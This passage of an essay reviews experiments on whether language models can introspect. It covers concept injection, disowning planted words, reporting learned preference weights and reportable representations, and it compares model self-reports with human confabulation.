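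Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word. In one trial that failed this test, the model denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state. It remarked that this was odd and changed its answer, having learned of the injection from its own words, as an observer would.

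An injection might just make a model say yes more often. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The pattern for "bread" might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, which it could do by claiming to detect a thought about it. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

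These results suggest that a yes from Opus 4.1 is fairly good evidence of an injection in this setting, but a no is very weak evidence against one. They do not support the rest of its answer, such as the claim that the thought felt like an intrusion, because nobody can check those details against a known state.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in no more than 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

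When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". The correct answers don't show access either, because injecting the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has recognised anything. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulation in people.

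Their controls also cast some doubt on whether the models notice injected thoughts. At many layers, a model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this was rarer, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. In 16% of its coherent replies to another question, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the detection seems to be real. But a false-alarm rate of zero without injections is weaker evidence of detection if injections themselves make a model agree with absurd claims.

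*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) helps explain why a model's ability to notice an injected concept can differ from its ability to name it. In Gemma3-27B, a smaller open model, features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer no when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. The researchers also found that refusal, which models learn when trained as assistants, hides much of the ability to notice. When they removed the activity pattern associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Yet some assistant training seems necessary, because the version of the model without it claimed to detect injected thoughts about 40% of the time whether or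 not there were any.

In most of these trials, the injected pattern was still present when the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. By default, the injection hardly affected how their main model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, answered. After they gave the model a document explaining how it could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. With other prompts, the model could also identify some injected concepts from a list of nine. It almost always identified programming correctly, but never cats or bread.

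This looks like evidence that the model detected the content of the injection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier injection may only have made certain words more likely, without the model recognizing anything. The results also varied greatly with the prompt and the model. The document that helped Qwen made a larger Llama model less accurate. In some conditions, the injection changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than its answers about the injection. The model did about as well when it was falsely told that researchers had retrained it as when it was told the truth, so it evidently could not tell what they had done.

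Being able to notice unusual activity would be of limited use to someone in Carl's position, because disliking people with a certain surname is normal for him, just as following learned associations is normal for a language model. A mechanism that responds to outside disturbances might never respond to these ordinary causes, which are the ones a reasoner would need to distinguish from inference.

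### Disowning a planted word

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model reads a sentence and the experimenter asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter then fills in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. Models typically say it was an accident.

A model could disown the planted word just from rereading the conversation, since bread has nothing to do with the sentence. To find out whether it also relies on its earlier activity, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word significantly less often, even though the text of the conversation was unchanged. In some cases it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept for comparison, to rule out that any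 disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting "bread" after the planted word did not have a similar effect.

This experiment bears more directly than the others on whether a reasoner can tell her own conclusion from one that something else put in her mind. The model has to distinguish a word that its own processing led to from one that somebody planted, and its answer depends partly on what it was representing before the word appeared. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments faced a similar problem and usually missed the switch.

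But Lindsey shows that the model has access to its earlier activity by getting it to make a mistake. The experimenter supplied the word "bread" whether or not the pattern was injected, so the pattern did not produce the word. When the model says it meant to say "bread", it is wrong about the cause. It seems to check whether its earlier activity matches the word, rather than whether the activity produced it. Lindsey suggests this kind of mechanism.

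Because nobody injects concepts in ordinary conversation, a match there is a good sign that a model's words are its own, but it is a much weaker sign of inference. The man who dreads slipping has a thought about the rain that matches his conclusion, so if he checked for a match, he would wrongly think he had inferred it. A model might similarly accept a planted conclusion as its own if it was about to reach that conclusion anyway. Even if it correctly identified a conclusion as its own, it might be unable to report whether it had reached that conclusion from premises or by association.

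### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the considerations that influence their choices, which is closer to asking about causes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each pair of options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher score

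*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is the value of a feature and each *w* is the weight the character gives it. The researchers picked the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on examples of choices and never showed them the weights.

They then estimated each model's actual weights from thousands of new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each feature. They then trained the models to report the weights of some characters correctly and tested them on other characters. The table gives the correlations between reported and actual weights.

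| **Preferences and training** | **GPT-4o** | **GPT-4o-mini** |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reported by models that had not learned them | .10 | −.01 |
| Random preferences, after the models learned them | .54 | .50 |
| Random preferences, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before training in reporting | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after training in reporting | .71 | .70 |

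After training, the models reported how they weigh features nearly as well as people do in the best studies. Common sense cannot explain their reports about the random preferences, and the models could not have worked out the weights from their own choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations.

However, Plunkett and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. When a model learned to choose low ceilings for Macbeth, it may also have learned to *describe* Macbeth as wanting them. Its report would then be accurate without depending on the weights that guide its choices. To rule this out, researchers would have to change those weights inside the model and see whether its reports changed to match. The results for preferences the models already had are also less secure, because a different model might have guessed those preferences from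 ordinary ideas about what such characters would want.

The reports also describe how a model generally chooses, not why it made a particular choice. Carl may know that he usually holds frequent job changes against applicants, and by how much, but he would still be wrong to say that the job changes led him to his conclusion about this applicant.

### The states a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic try to identify which of its states a model could report at a given moment. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they find, for each word, the pattern of activity that tends to make the model write that word now or later, on average across a thousand texts. The pattern for "soccer" can be active while the model is writing about something else, so that the model could report it if asked. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to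 think of a sport and name it, the "soccer" pattern was prominent just before the model answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

They then split the model's representations of various concepts into reportable patterns and a remainder, and replaced each separately. In one test, the model had to name something it was thinking of. In another, it had to answer a two-step question, like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

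| **What the researchers replaced** | **New item among the five likeliest replies** | **Two-step answer changed to fit the replacement** |
|---|---|---|
| The reportable part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The reportable part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the representations used for naming, and 10–15% in those used for the two-step questions. The remainder's 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the reportable patterns fixed, so even that 28% came mostly through those patterns.

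An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 offers some hope that models can report their reasons. When the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" is active among its reportable patterns, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. A model that reported "spider" would therefore be naming something its answer depended on.

But a state can be available for report without influencing the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the reportable pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The pattern for Spanish was active about as often in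 all of these tasks. So while continuing the passage, the model could have truthfully reported that it was representing Spanish, but not that this reportable pattern made it write in Spanish. It must have relied on information about the language held in some other form.

Models also use information that is not in reportable form. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the reportable patterns. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered correctly. The question had put the information into reportable form. So if someone asks a model why it broke a line where it did, an accurate answer may come from a state that the question created. Anthropic also lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts among the things a model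 can do without its reportable patterns.

The method finds only patterns that correspond to single words or parts of words. This limits its use for studying inference, because a word such as "spider", or "Texas" in the Dallas experiment, is not a premise. Lindsey's injections also used single concepts, and he suggests trying whole statements in future. Until someone does, these experiments can show that a model can name something it is representing, but not that it can report a belief from which it drew a conclusion.

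Researchers could use the Spanish passages to test whether a model knows what caused its answer. After each task, they could ask the model whether its representation of the word "Spanish" had affected its answer, and compare its reply with what happened when they replaced that representation. A model with access to causes should say yes after naming an author and no after continuing the passage. The researchers would also need to ask the same question of a near-copy that had only read the conversation, in case the right replies were easy to guess. None of the experiments described here did this.
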